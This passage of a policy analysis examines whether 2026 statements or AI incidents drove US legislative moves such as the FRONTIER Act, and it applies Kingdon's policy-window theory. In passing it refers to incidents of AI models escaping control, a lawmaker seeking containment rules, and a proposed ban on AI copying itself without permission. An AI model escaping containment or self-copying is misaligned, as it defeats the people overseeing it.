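Incidents account for most of the reasons for action. Subramanyam's case is the clearest. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that he wanted new wording in an existing bill after the attack. We have a version of the bill from before his request, and the change he wanted addresses the kind of failure that had just occurred. This is closer to conclusive evidence of influence than anything that connects the employees' letter to Congress.

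Whistleblowers are the next most likely influence. The ten representatives dated their letter 15 September, eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) notes that a former Anthropic researcher had recently accused developers of "gambling with our lives". Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026) criticised Congress on 9 September for failing to act on insiders' warnings. The researcher's accusation may help explain why the representatives wrote in mid-September, though the August recess could also account for much of the delay. Twenty advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September and cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers.

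None of the lawmakers in the table gave voters as a reason, although Roll Call reported that the public was growing more sceptical of AI and elections were weeks away. Politicians rarely admit that they are acting to win votes, so this is weak evidence that voters didn't influence them. None of them cited the employees' letter in this coverage either. Cruz said he shared concerns about "warnings on AI safety", which could refer to the letter, the whistleblowers or both. He was also working on his own bill about catastrophic risk.

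These accounts still don't establish whether statements or incidents moved governments. A legislator who had worried about AI since 2023 would probably cite the Hugging Face attack anyway, because a recent event is more persuasive than an old petition. Representative Ted Lieu, for example, signed both the Extinction statement and the September 2026 letter. He had described his fears about AI in a newspaper article in January 2023, before either 2023 statement, so his concern didn't begin with them.

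### Kingdon's policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon offered an account of how events and ideas combine. He based it on 247 interviews with people involved in health and transport policy in Washington. He argued that three processes, which he called streams, run mostly independently:

- **Problems.** Officials notice a condition and come to think that government should do something about it. Statistics, complaints or a disaster can draw their attention to it.
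- **Policies.** Specialists develop proposals, often for years before anyone in power is interested. The survivors tend to be technically workable, affordable and acceptable to other specialists.
- **Politics.** Elections, public opinion and pressure from organised groups make leaders more or less willing to act.

A policy window is a short period in which advocates, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, can bring problems, proposals and politics together. A disaster, a new government or a scheduled event such as a budget can open one. Policy entrepreneurs need a proposal ready, because the window may close before they can write one. They also spend years "softening up" officials and the public, so that an idea no longer sounds strange when a window opens.

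Kingdon thought a disaster was usually not enough by itself. In his interviews, crises mattered most when they reinforced an existing worry or when several similar events followed each other. The incidents of 2026 met both conditions, since people had warned for years about models escaping control and three companies disclosed problems within about two months.

The policy stream was ready too. Besides the FRONTIER Act, senators had Warner's bill, which would create an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report dangerous incidents within 72 hours. The politics were less favourable. The president was calling fears about AI a hoax, and Speaker Mike Johnson offered "steady hands" but no legislation. Johnson also cancelled a day of votes in mid-September, so the House left early for a recess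 that would last through the elections. Schatz wanted senators to take up AI after the elections, or to come back before then if a catastrophe occurred.

Kingdon's account fits these events well, but it could also have fitted other outcomes. We can say the window was closed because Cruz blocked Warner's bill, but we could have said it was open if Congress had passed the bill. To test the account, researchers need to measure the window separately from the result, for example by counting hearings and the hours leaders set aside for AI, and then check whether open windows lead to more laws.

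### Do statements need an incident?

Statements may matter only when an incident gives officials a reason to reconsider policy. The two statements of autumn 2025 fit this view. They had famous supporters and precise requests, but no event like the Hugging Face attack had given officials such a reason, and the US government did nothing that the statements asked for.

The measures of June 2026 fit the hypothesis less well, because the administration became more cautious and controlled access to Mythos before the July attack became public. They would fit better if a striking new model also counted as an opportunity, as ChatGPT may have been in 2023, but the hypothesis would then be very hard to refute. Companies now release striking models every few months, so almost any policy would follow one.

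The employees' letter should have been a strong case. It appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure, its signatories worked for the companies concerned, and two of those companies endorsed it. But none of the measures announced by early October clearly adopted its request. The hypothesis is only that a statement needs an incident to succeed, so this doesn't refute it. Still, the summer of 2026 provides no clear example of a statement succeeding because of an incident. The former Anthropic researcher's warning is a better candidate, since legislators acted within days of it, but it was one person's warning, not a collective statement.

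### Do statements prepare ideas for later?

The other hypothesis is that statements supply ideas that governments adopt later, when an incident forces them to act. This influence would be easy to miss, because the statement might look like a failure for years.

The FRONTIER Act's audits resemble a request in the Pause letter, and its sponsors had the text ready when the attack became public. But audits also appeared in the EU's draft law of 2021, so the idea need not have come from a statement. Subramanyam's request for containment rules counts slightly against the hypothesis, because he had to seek new wording after the attack. Campaigners had warned about loss of control since at least 2023, and the organisers of the red lines call had suggested banning AI that copies itself without permission.

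The evidence that statements helped to prepare a coalition is stronger. Of the 20 groups that wrote to Senate leaders in September, eight had supported the Pro-Human AI Declaration, including Common Cause, Public Citizen and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. Beyer also spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September, the date on his letter to House leaders. The declaration may have brought together groups that seldom work together, allowing them to respond quickly after the summer's incidents. Or the groups may have known each other already, in which case the same alliance produced both the declaration and the September letter. Emails from before March would help show which explanation is right.

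Statements and incidents could both have moved governments. In Kingdon's account, advocates need preparation and an opportunity, so a statement might help them form a coalition in March, and an incident might get lawmakers to listen to them in July. Lawmakers would cite the incident whether or not the statement had mattered, so the origin of the wording in their bills is better evidence of what influenced them than the reasons they give in speeches.

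### How much can a handful of cases support?

The November statement is too recent to judge, which leaves four. On a generous count, two of them were followed within about three months by a federal step towards more oversight. The June directives followed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and the accord and the task force followed the employees' letter. Of the four statements, only the employees' letter came after a public incident like the Hugging Face attack. This is very weak evidence that incidents matter, because if they made no difference and the two apparent successes fell at random among the four statements, the employees' letter would still be one of them half the time.

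There are also too few cases to separate the possible explanations, a problem James Fearon described. Unlike the autumn 2025 statements, the employees' letter followed an incident, but AI models had also become more capable, companies had endorsed the request, and elections were closer.

Adding the 2023 statements would not help much, because they came out under a different president and concerned much weaker models. The same statement that failed in 2025 might have done better under Biden. The later statements all appeared during Trump's second term, but his administration's approach changed during that term.

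These cases are better suited to ruling out particular claims, such as that the employees' letter produced the FRONTIER Act. Researchers can also use them to make predictions before the evidence arrives. The task force's report is due around 1 February 2027. If it recommends international tools for pacing automated AI research, the employees' letter becomes a plausible source, since neither the accord nor Warner's bill was about pacing. If it recommends only better containment and faster incident reporting, the Hugging Face attack would be enough to explain those recommendations.
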